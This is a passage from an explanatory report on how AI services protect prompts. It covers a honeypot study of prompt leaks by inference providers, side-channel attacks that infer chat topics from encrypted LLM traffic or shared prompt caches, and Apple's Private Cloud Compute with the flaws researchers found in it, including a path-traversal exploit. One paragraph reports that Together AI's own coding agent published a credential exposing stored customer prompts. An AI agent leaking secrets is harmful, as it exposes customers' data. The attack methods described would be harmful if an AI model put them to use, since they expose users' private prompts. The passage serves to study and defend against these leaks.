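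The clearest failure of privacy settings involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings had no visible effect. Dragos saw the same behaviour when it sent prompts to American companies that resell the lab's models, so data from those prompts was going back to the lab. Later, a program on another cloud service tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts to this lab's models, but not those mentioned in prompts to other models.

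The lab also kept some of what it received. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concluded that whoever posted the full link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. A stored list of links would explain the posting equally well, but storing even the links from a zero-retention request would break the company's promise.

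### Replies from OpenRouter and the providers

OpenRouter published *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) on November 22. By then, it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 *endpoints*, the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model. Some belonged to providers Dragos had flagged, and others lost the status as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven leaks. Dragos's findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously, check whether providers forward requests to third parties, and restore zero-retention status only after validation.

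A router can do this more easily than its customers can, because it chooses where requests go. But OpenRouter gives developers some control. They can restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints, or use a separate setting to exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them.

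MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose models many other companies host, published its explanation on November 24. According to anoni.net, MiniMax said its security monitoring had fetched the links. The monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. MiniMax has switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anything else from prompts or responses had reached third parties.

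This account closely resembles what Dragos observed at the unnamed lab, and a log of web addresses could have supplied the link that appeared on Feishu. But it comes from the company under suspicion, which has in effect admitted that a security system ignored the zero-retention setting. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It told customers who had used three of those models on its platform to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke leaked keys and passwords.

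On November 21, Together AI, an American company that hosts models, disclosed a different failure, in which one of its own AI coding agents had published a credential in a public code repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts that Together had collected for software testing, mostly on four days between June 24 and July 14. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded the prompts and then tested secrets found in them. The downloaded prompts included five decoys that security researchers had planted. The dates would fit Dragos's earliest break-in, but the match is a guess because Dragos has not named the three companies.

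Novita and Phala have published statements too, and OpenRouter notes that some affected providers have not. Dragos advises developers to choose the provider themselves, check that a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Remote attestation could keep companies along the route from reading prompts, but it would not stop every intruder. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who exploited a flaw in its model-running software on November 8 could have watched requests running in confidential mode.

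### How far the findings reach

The test raises an alarm only when somebody uses a planted secret. It would miss a thief who sells the prompts as text, an engineer who reads one out of curiosity, or a company that trains a model on them. A provider that triggered no alarms may therefore still fail to keep prompts private, and three is the minimum number of compromised providers. The risk per prompt can't be calculated by dividing a couple of hundred stolen keys by two million prompts, which gives 0.01%, because the thefts were concentrated at particular companies and times. Bait sent to one of those companies a week earlier might have revealed nothing.

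The planted prompts were also unusual because they were full of keys and links, which attract both thieves and security filters. MiniMax's monitoring, as the company describes it, would have found no link to visit in a cardiologist's letter. The experiment gives good evidence that outsiders could obtain whole prompts at some providers, but much weaker evidence about how often anyone takes an interest in ordinary prompts.

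Most of the reported findings concern routers, resellers and companies that host other firms' models. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the maker's own app avoid most of these intermediaries. Dragos considers going directly to the company that provides the service the option with the least exposure, although a break-in there or an agreement to share data could still expose a prompt. The results therefore don't establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep prompts private.

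Dragos sells security services and has an interest in alarming results, but its central claims have some outside support. OpenRouter investigated and removed three providers, and MiniMax has admitted to opening links from zero-retention requests. The three break-ins are harder to assess because Dragos has not named the compromised providers, OpenRouter has not named the ones it removed, and neither has said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter could warn its own customers, but people who bought directly from a compromised provider depend on that provider to tell them.

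## What encrypted traffic and response times reveal

The thieves in Dragos's test needed a plaintext copy of a prompt, but an eavesdropper can learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a reply. Another customer of the same service can sometimes tell from a fast reply that somebody has already sent the same text. The evidence for both leaks comes from controlled experiments rather than recorded attacks.

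### Packet sizes and the topic of a chat

A chatbot usually *streams* its reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so the user can start reading at once. TLS hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted packet is as long as its plaintext plus a small fixed amount. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi can therefore see the size and timing of each packet. If each packet carries one word, a reply beginning "Your heart is" shows up as words of four, five and two letters. Many sentences fit those lengths, but far fewer make sense as an answer to a medical question. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to guess the text from the lengths. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and worked out the topic of 55%.

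In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognise a topic when services send tokens in groups. The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

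The researchers scored the classifiers on *precision* (the share of flagged chats that are on the topic) and *recall* (the share of chats on the topic that get flagged), combined into one number. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. (The paper's summary gives 17, but its detailed results show 13.) Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

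The test favoured the eavesdropper. Almost every version of the money laundering question has the same answer, so the replies probably had a similar shape, and the other questions were about unrelated topics such as rainbows and coding courses. A classifier that can distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about rainbows may not be able to distinguish them from questions about tax evasion.

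### How often the eavesdropper would be wrong

Few chats are about money laundering, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an internet provider watches a million chats a day, and 100 of them are on the topic. If its detector catches half of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it raises 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 5% of its alarms are right. If one chat in 100 were on the topic, as might happen in an app for lawyers, the same detector would raise 5,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and 83% of its alarms would be right.

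McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto a mix of 10,000 unrelated chats for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch between 5% and 20% of the target chats with 100% precision. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes this as surveillance with no false alarms, but adds that the figures are projections limited by the test data.

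The test was too small to establish 100% precision. When McDonald and Bar Or set the detector to catch half of the target chats, its projected precision for several models fell straight from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test chats would produce that fall, so the 100% apparently means there were no false alarms in a test of that size. A detector that wrongly flags one unrelated chat in 1,000 would raise no false alarms in such a test about one time in ten. If it caught 20% of the target chats, its precision in the projected mix would be about 2%.

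An eavesdropper would get more accurate results by watching the same person for a long time. With the detector in the example, someone who asks about the topic every day for a month would trigger about 15 alarms, while a typical innocent user would almost certainly trigger none. The errors may not be random, though. A bank's compliance officer, for example, might trigger false alarms every week. Some eavesdroppers also don't need high precision. A police force that wants a list of people to question might accept 5%, even though most people on the list would be wrongly flagged.

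### Padding and batching

Providers can hide packet sizes by *padding*, or adding random characters to each packet. Cloudflare adopted padding after the 2024 attack. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. OpenAI pads streamed replies from its API by default. This sends a little extra data, and developers can turn it off if they trust the network.

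In a test on Azure, padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. However, McDonald and Bar Or projected that a classifier with a similar score, 93.4% on one model, would be right about only 2.3% of the chats it flagged when set to catch one target chat in ten. They therefore consider the padded service safe in practice against current techniques, but warn that better techniques may come.

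*Batching* sends several tokens together, which hides the lengths of individual tokens and the pauses between them but makes the text arrive in bursts. In simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models, but GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the researchers don't know why. Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time and still scored about 99%. A server can also mix fake packets into the stream, which keeps the text flowing but doubles or triples the traffic. Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate gives the strongest protection, but it uses the most bandwidth and adds the most delay.

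Padding each token also fails to stop a leak from *speculative decoding*, in which a server guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the ones the main model agrees with. Predictable text yields more tokens per step than surprising text, so the number sent at once depends on the content. According to *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), an eavesdropper could still identify prompts and replies with more than 50% accuracy after the server had padded every token to the maximum size. Without padding, the attack picked the right prompt from 50 known ones more than 75% of the time with each of four speculative decoding schemes, compared with 2% for random guessing, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. When the model's replies were more random, accuracy fell as low as 24% for one scheme.

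A more practical gap lies in the apps that other companies build on these models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic padded and batched replies in their own chatbots, so an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. But a company that builds a health chatbot on OpenAI's API, for example, receives the protected stream at its own server and often passes the text to the user one token at a time, using standard web software that adds no padding. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot like this on GPT-4o and sent it medical questions, each with one of ten labels. Their classifier picked the right label from the traffic alone 92% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On GPT-4o's API, where OpenAI batched the tokens, it was right 73% of the time.

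They then tried to recover whole conversations, and got back about 70% of the information in each one on average. The eavesdropper in these tests had a lot of help, because they could use the same app as the victim, had already collected thousands of sample conversations from it, and knew what kind of question the victim was asking. It is much harder to recover the conversation of somebody who pastes a cardiologist's letter into a general chatbot, but using a symptom checker with a fixed questionnaire is closer to the tested case.

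### What the 2026 work adds

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten open models on their own server and sent each one 60 prompts 100 times, recording 60,000 chats. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summaries, code and mathematics. A classifier that used only the traffic of the replies identified the category 67.4% of the time on prompts it had never seen (the abstract gives 76.7%), against 16.7% for guessing. The classifier only had to choose from a fixed list of broad categories, and knowing that someone asked for a summary doesn't reveal that it was of a medical letter. The study didn't test any commercial chatbots.

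In more than 95% of cases, classifiers could identify which of the ten models was replying. This helps an eavesdropper choose the right detector, because they have to train a separate one for each model. The strongest signal came from how packets cluster into bursts, and classifiers that used bursts alone did almost as well as those that used everything. This suggests that hiding only the packet sizes or only the timing would be inadequate.

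AI agents also leak information because they make many requests in a pattern that depends on the task. In the same study, teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, and one agent's traffic identified the task 66% to 78% of the time. Running the model at home does not necessarily solve this. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on a user's own computer and look things up online. The agents visited 70 to 140 websites per task. From the addresses and timing of those visits alone, the researchers recovered more than 73% of the prompt's request and subject knowledge, by their own measure of similarity.

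### Fast replies from a shared cache

*Prompt caching* can leak information to other customers rather than to eavesdroppers. A server can save a prompt's key/value tensors, which are the model's intermediate results, and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. This can make processing several times faster, and OpenAI has charged 90% less for cached text. The reply also starts sooner, so if all customers share one cache, a fast reply can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

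In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account, then sent one with the same first 95% from an "attacker" account. They compared 250 response times for the attacker's prompts with 250 for fresh random prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, including Microsoft's Azure, Perplexity and OpenAI, different customers shared a cache. At OpenAI, this affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared cached prompts only within one organisation, as the companies' documentation described.

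That strict threshold is for testing whether a provider caches at all. It is harder to tell from a single reply whether a prompt matched something in the cache. The replies that were most clearly fast almost always came from real matches, but many matches were too slow to stand out, and with short prompts the method did no better than chance.

Gu and colleagues could not use the leak to read an unknown prompt. The attacker would have to guess it token by token, one wrong guess would ruin everything after it, and each guess goes into the cache, where it spoils later measurements. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three laboratory attacks that reconstructed victims' prompts every time. Gu and colleagues found that one of these ran without network delays, relied on knowing what sort of prompts to expect, and needed more than 200 measurements for each token. Real servers are also busy, which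 can make the signal unreliable, as the title of *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) suggests. A more realistic danger is that an attacker confirms a guess. If a clinic's app sends every letter in the same template, the attacker may only have to guess a name or a diagnosis.

### Separate caches, and how a router merged them

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI fixed the shared cache. According to *Prompt Caching 101*, OpenAI shares caches only within an organisation and caches only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, an independent guide, lists Claude's caches as separate for each workspace on Anthropic's API and for each organisation on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Colleagues who share an account could still in principle detect one another's prompts.

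These protections assume that each account belongs to one customer, but a router can send many customers' requests through a single account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found no cache sharing between two customers who went directly to the provider, but found sharing at all three providers when they went through OpenRouter, which used its own account for everybody. Groq's responses include how much of a prompt came from the cache, so timing was unnecessary, and every reported count showed a match with the other customer's prompt. Timing revealed the sharing at Fireworks, and at OpenAI 4.8% of requests matched. Customers who used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter had separate caches. Fahey used random prompts and did not try to reconstruct anybody's text. He reported the problem to OpenRouter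 in November 2025, and the company may have changed its setup since.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for every user. They expect this to preserve most of the computing time that caching saves, because strangers rarely send long prompts with the same opening. Less would be preserved in apps that put the same long instructions before every user's message, and *Mirage* (2026) identifies the lost reuse of that shared text as the drawback of full separation. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes tying cached entries to the customer who created them while still allowing customers to reuse common text, and *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request while running nearly as fast as full sharing. A provider could also delay cached replies so that they look like fresh ones. This would still save computing time, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

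### Whether private compute closes these leaks

Apple requires its Private Cloud Compute servers to use *stateless processing*, meaning they keep no data from a request after handling it. This would close the cache leak, because nothing from one user's request would remain for another user's request to reuse. Meta has switched off the persistent cache in its private system. A confidential virtual machine does not close the leak by itself, since the software inside it could share a cache between users and its attestation would still be valid.

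Sealed hardware protects even less against traffic analysis. The server still sends its reply across the internet, and neither memory encryption nor attestation changes the size or timing of the packets. Some designs send requests through a *relay*, a server run by a third party that hides the user's network address from the provider. However, somebody on the café Wi-Fi can still watch the packets travel between the relay and the phone, and auditors found a timing flaw in Google's relay. None of the experiments above tested Apple's, Google's or Meta's private systems, so the size of the leak there is unknown.

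The operators could pad or batch replies inside the protected server, with the same overhead as any other provider. For a task such as summarising a letter, the phone could also wait for the finished text, so that an eavesdropper would learn little more than its total length. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier given only the volume of a reply still identified the category of the prompt 37% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

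## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, step by step

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into iPhones, iPads and Macs. It handles requests that are too demanding for the device. Most of the evidence about it is a published design, along with the server software and some of its source code. The design describes what Apple intends the system to do and gives outsiders something to check. It can't prove that the servers in the data centre behave as described, so the faults that outsiders have found matter as much as the design.

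### The five requirements

Apple built the system around five requirements and kept them when it extended the service to Google's cloud in 2026, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

*Stateless computation* means that a server uses a person's data only to answer that person's request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in a log or for debugging. Apple's staff must not be able to see the data, even while the model is processing it.

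*Enforceable guarantees* are protections that the technology imposes regardless of what anyone decides. Apple must therefore be able to constrain and analyse every component the protection depends on. A load balancer does not meet this requirement because of what it may log, so the protection must not depend on it.

*No privileged runtime access* means that engineers have no special access to a running server, even during a serious outage, and cannot add it while the server runs.

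*Non-targetability* means that an attacker who wants one person's data has to attack the whole system, and so risks discovery. In a conventional service, every application server typically has a password for the entire customer database, so a break-in at one server exposes every customer. Apple wants a captured server to give the attacker only the requests that reach it.

*Verifiable transparency* means that researchers can check whether Apple meets the other four requirements and whether the software they inspected is the software Apple is running. Without it, the public would have to trust that Apple met the other four.

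### From the phone to the server

Suppose the user with the cardiologist's letter opens it in the Notes app and asks for a summary. Software on the device decides whether the on-device model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered this software on a Mac and an iPhone. In their tests, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summaries, tables and suggested email replies went to the cloud. The software chooses without telling the user, and Apple offers no setting that keeps every request on the device.

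The service is free to users and expensive to run, so Apple has to check that a request comes from a genuine Apple device that has not used up its allowance. Checking the user's account, as an ordinary service does, would tie the request to a name, so Apple uses two kinds of token instead. The device first proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible, and receives a long-lived token. It then shows this token to a separate service, which issues a batch of one-time tokens, one for each request. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) found that devices try to keep about 50 one-time tokens in stock. Those expire after about 12 hours, while a long-lived token lasts for at least several days.

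This would protect nobody if Apple could record which token it gave to which device. Apple prevents that with a *blind signature*, a way of signing something without seeing it. It is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto the page inside.

In a toy version of the arithmetic with very small numbers, Apple publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, Apple raises it to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

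1. The device picks a token, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends Apple the remainder, 7.
2. Apple signs 7. The result of 7⁷ divided by 33 leaves 28, which Apple sends back.
3. The device divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, a number that Apple has not seen.
4. Later, the device spends token 5 with signature 14. Apple works out 14³, which is 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, so it accepts the token.

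Apple's records contain 7 and 28 for the first exchange, and 5 and 14 for the second. A device that had picked token 2 and blinding number 26 would also have sent 7, so Apple can't work out from the 7 which token the device picked. In the real system the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and practically any token could have produced any given signature request.

The signature hides who owns a token, but the request also carries the phone's network address, so the phone sends the request through a relay using a standard called Oblivious HTTP. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among the companies that run these relays. The relay learns the phone's address but cannot read the request. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this protection fails if Apple and the relay company share address information, which the cryptography does not prevent. The Identity Service is outside this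 arrangement, so Apple does learn which devices have signed up.

The phone now requests a list of servers, which Apple calls *nodes*. The load balancer receives the name of the requested model, but nothing that identifies the user, and returns nodes that are likely to be free. The phone checks each node's certificate and checks its attestation against the transparency log. It then encrypts the letter as in the earlier example, but includes a separately encrypted copy of the key for each node that passed. The long-lived token goes inside the encrypted package and a one-time token goes on the outside.

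Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the package, which it cannot open. A node unlocks the key, decrypts the letter, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter. The letter therefore exists in plaintext only on the phone and inside the nodes that process it.

These protections cover only requests that go to Private Cloud Compute. *AppleStorm*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, distinguished this traffic from Siri's, which went to other Apple servers. The speaker said that the two kinds of traffic had different terms of use and privacy policies within the same app, and asked whether the audience could tell them apart.

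### What the node can and cannot do

Zhou and colleagues describe a node as essentially a Mac running a customised version of iOS with as few components as possible. Each node has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips that also protects passcodes on iPhones. It protects the private keys that decrypt users' requests, and Apple designed it so that nobody can copy those keys out.

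When a node starts, its Secure Enclave loads a list of code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular node. The node can run only code on this list, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. Much AI software generates new code as it runs, for speed, but the node can't, because an attacker could use this to run code that isn't on the list.

Apple left out the tools that engineers normally use to manage a server. The node has no remote shell (a program for typing commands into a distant machine), no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. The only logs and metrics that can leave it are those Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. The hurried administrator from the first section could not log in to it. The drawback is that Apple's engineers have less information when something goes wrong.

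The node's software deletes a request's data once it has sent the reply. Dittmar and colleagues note that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read, so deletion depends on the software working correctly. Apple therefore added two precautions in case it does not. The Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the data disk at every reboot and never saves them, so anything left on the disk is unreadable after the next reboot. The node also periodically discards and replaces the areas of memory that handled user data. If a bug prevents deletion, data could still remain on the disk until the next reboot, or in memory until the next replacement.

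Apple also assumes that some attackers will have physical access to a node and the skill to defeat part of its hardware protection. During manufacturing, Apple photographs the components at high resolution, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an outside observer monitors them. The node gets the certificate that phones require only after these checks. They should make it expensive to tamper with many servers, but Apple accepts that someone might still capture a few.

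### Target diffusion

Apple spreads requests across nodes so that an attacker who captures one cannot steer a particular person's requests to it. This is called *target diffusion*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apple runs 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypts its request so that only 40 of them, chosen at random, can decrypt it. An attacker who has captured one node could decrypt 40 in every 10,000 requests, or 0.4%. If the attacker has captured 100 nodes, the chance that a request avoids all of them is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 67%, so the attacker could decrypt about 33% of requests.

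These percentages are upper limits, because the attacker needs the encrypted request as well as the key. If one node handles each request and the load balancer has not been compromised, a single captured node receives 0.01% of requests and 100 captured nodes receive 1%. To decrypt 33%, the attacker would have to collect encrypted requests meant for other nodes, for example by taking over the load balancer.

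An attacker who controlled the load balancer might put captured nodes on every list. But they could not tell from the load balancer whose phone sent a request, so they could not target one person alone. They would have to target a large share of all users, and Apple says a statistical audit of the selections could detect this. To pick out one person by network address, the attacker would also have to break into the relay.

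The protection is weaker over a long period than for a single request. With the same invented numbers, someone who uses the service ten times a day sends about 300 requests a month. An attacker with one captured node and access to all the encrypted traffic would have about a 70% chance of opening at least one of them. Target diffusion stops the attacker from choosing whose requests to open, but an opened request can still identify the person, as the cardiologist's letter does with the patient's name at the top.

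### What Apple lets researchers inspect

In October 2024, Apple published a Security Guide and opened the system to outside researchers, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production release. Researchers can download an image, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the entry in the transparency log.

Apple has up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish its image, or until a relevant software update comes out, if that is sooner. Phones accept a release as soon as it is in the log, so they may send data to software that nobody outside Apple has yet been able to examine. If researchers later found a flaw, people could already have sent requests to that software. Even before the image is published, the log prevents Apple from hiding that the release exists.

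The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can start any published release, send it requests, change it and watch what happens. The environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which no earlier Apple tool had offered. However, it uses demonstration models and a simulated graphics chip, so it is useful for finding software faults but much less so for finding faults in the data centre's hardware.

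Apple has also released source code for some components, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program that sends requests from a user's device, and the filter that limits what a node can log. The rest is available only as *binaries*, the machine code that the processor runs. Dittmar and colleagues found that these lack the labels that would help a person follow them. They also object that Apple does not offer *reproducible builds*, which would let anyone compile the published source code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint in the log. Without reproducible builds, a researcher who has read the source code still has to reverse-engineer the binary to check that it does the same thing.

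Apple pays for reports of security flaws in Private Cloud Compute. The top reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that can run any code with any permissions on a node. A remote attack that obtains a user's request data earns up to $250,000, and one that does so from a privileged position in the network earns up to $150,000. Getting a node to run code that its attestation does not cover earns up to $100,000, and finding an accidental leak caused by a configuration error earns up to $50,000. Apple has since doubled its top reward for the most sophisticated attacks on its products to $2 million, but it still lists $1 million for Private Cloud Compute.

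### What independent researchers have found

Outsiders have since published at least three sets of flaws. None exposed the text of anyone's prompt, but some matter much more for privacy than others.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol. They then altered the tokens stored on their own devices to see what Apple's servers would accept. According to Apple's documentation, the servers check whether a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, but requests still worked after the researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac. A "one-time" token worked two to five times. The node accepted a long-lived token even after they overwrote its signature with zeros. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in Apple's source code, where a setting that is off by default controls whether a failed check stops the request.

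These faults mostly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service, but another finding bears more directly on privacy. Each one-time token contains a fingerprint computed from the long-lived token and a random value, so anyone who has all three can link a request to its long-lived token. Only the node processing the request receives all three. An attacker who had captured that node could group the requests it opened by device, though the tokens would not reveal the owner's name. The researchers reported these findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

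They also sent the model thousands of test questions between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. They present this as confirmation that the service is stateless. It is good evidence that the model does not use stored history, but a server that secretly saved every prompt would have given the same answers, so evidence of deletion has to come from inspecting the server's software.

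Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker who can run software on a victim's Mac could steal the tokens and use them on another Mac. The attack, which they called Serpent, worked on macOS 26, released in 2025. Apple's service counted the attacker's requests against the victim's daily allowance, and an attacker who had used up their own allowance regained access immediately. The victim had no way to cancel the stolen tokens. The attack does not reveal the victim's prompts, but the privacy protections make it harder to stop, because the relay hides the thief's address from Apple and nothing in the token ties it to its rightful owner.

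Apple paid the researchers a reward and moved the tokens to a more protected store in macOS 26.2. According to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*, this makes theft harder but is not a complete fix. Zhou and colleagues recommend binding each token cryptographically to its user, which Apple would have to do without creating the kind of identifier that the blind signature is meant to avoid.

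The most serious fault is in the node itself. Drinor Selmanaj, of the company Sentry Security, found it in the first program that a node runs when it starts, which downloads and unpacks other software. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes the method. The program did not check the file names inside an archive (a bundle of files), so a name with instructions to move up through the folders could place a file outside its intended folder. Selmanaj built an archive containing a valid software package, so that the node would finish starting, and a hidden configuration file for the logging service. The node then restarted its ordinary programs, as it does at every start, but this partial restart did not wipe the data disk. The logging service read the file, started up and sent its records to a server that Selmanaj controlled.

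The records included the app that made each request, the type of task, the number of tokens in the prompt and reply, and how long the model took. They did not include the text of prompts or replies, according to ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). An eavesdropper can learn similar counts and timings from encrypted traffic, but those in the records were exact and came with the app's name.

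The fault also exposed a gap in attestation, which covered the node's approved software but not the files on its data disk, even though those files could change what the software did. A node with the malicious file would have produced the same measurements as a clean one, so a phone would have sent it the letter. Reading the published code and comparing fingerprints would not have been enough to detect the file.

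The attack required a privileged position in the network, according to Apple's description in *CVE-2026-20685*, MITRE's official record of the flaw. Selmanaj tested it only in the Virtual Research Environment, and nothing suggests that anyone used it on a production server. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid $150,000, the maximum listed for an attack from a privileged network position. The research programme worked as Apple intended, since an outsider used Apple's tools to find a real flaw. But the discovery took one skilled person, and probably few people have the time and ability to search for the next one.

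### The 2024 criticisms, and what Apple has answered

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design within days of the 2024 announcement, before Apple had released any software. Its review, *PCC*, calls the conventional security excellent and mostly criticizes the parts specific to AI and the details Apple had left out.

Its reviewers doubted how much Apple, a notoriously secretive company, would let outsiders see. Apple's releases since then, which all three sets of findings above relied on, have resolved much of that doubt, but reproducible builds are missing and the published source code is limited. Trail of Bits also wanted to know exactly what the node's logs contain. Apple published the source code of the log filter, and Selmanaj's attack showed which details the logging service could be made to send out.

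Training models on users' requests would break Apple's promise to keep nothing, because a trained model retains traces of its training data. Apple promised in its announcement to use the data only to fulfil the request, and its current Security Guide describes ways of running models but lists no application for training them. This commitment is stronger than an ordinary privacy policy because Apple would have to put different software in the public log to break it.

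Trail of Bits warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees while Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple makes the chip, signs the software and certifies the node, so the phone depends on Apple at each step. The transparency log makes it harder for Apple to run altered software unnoticed, but it does not give the phone a check that is independent of Apple. For the servers in Google's cloud, Apple promises at least two roots of trust from separate vendors for the components that could leak user data. It has made no equivalent promise for nodes built on its own chips.

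The reviewers were also concerned that Apple's graphics chips had been tested less in AI work than NVIDIA's. Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a shared machine read data that another had left in the graphics chip's memory, including a language model's replies. Apple's M2 chips were among those affected. Target diffusion helps because an attacker cannot arrange to share a node with a chosen victim. But none of the published findings concerns the graphics chip, and the simulated chip in the research environment would probably not reveal a flaw of this kind.

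Trail of Bits also questioned the statistical audit of the load balancer. It argued that an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and some nodes could probably fake the statistics unless the auditors took their measurements from the network itself. Apple did not explain in its announcement who carries out the audit or where the data comes from.

### How the design has grown

Apple designed the 2024 system around a single request that a node answers and then deletes. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded an expansion of the Security Guide on July 7, 2026, and the Guide now also covers nodes that generate images, synthesise speech and describe recordings from home security cameras. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, covered what outside apps must tell users if they send data to Private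 Cloud Compute. A few months earlier, researchers studying the system had to disable their Macs' security features to send it their own requests.

Some of the additions complicate the original requirements. According to the contents list that ConductAtlas reproduces, a "Multi-Turn Agent" handles conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it carries a limited amount of data from one request to the next. This is compatible with stateless computation if the node deletes the data when the conversation ends. But an attacker who captured the node could read several turns of a conversation, whereas the original design sent each request separately.

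Nodes now also check one another. When one node needs help from a second, it validates the second node's attestation on the phone's behalf, which Apple calls *transitive trust*. This lets a large model or a complicated task run across several machines without the phone having to check each one. However, a fault in the first node's checking code could send the letter to a machine that the phone would have rejected.

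The Guide also has a chapter on settings and files that Apple can change while a node is running, and an appendix listing the services that accept such changes. A node's behaviour depends on these settings and files as well as on its code, and Selmanaj's attack worked by changing a configuration file. Researchers who want to know what a node does with a letter must therefore find out which settings it is running with and whether the attestation covers them.

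## Confidential processors and Apple's move to Google Cloud

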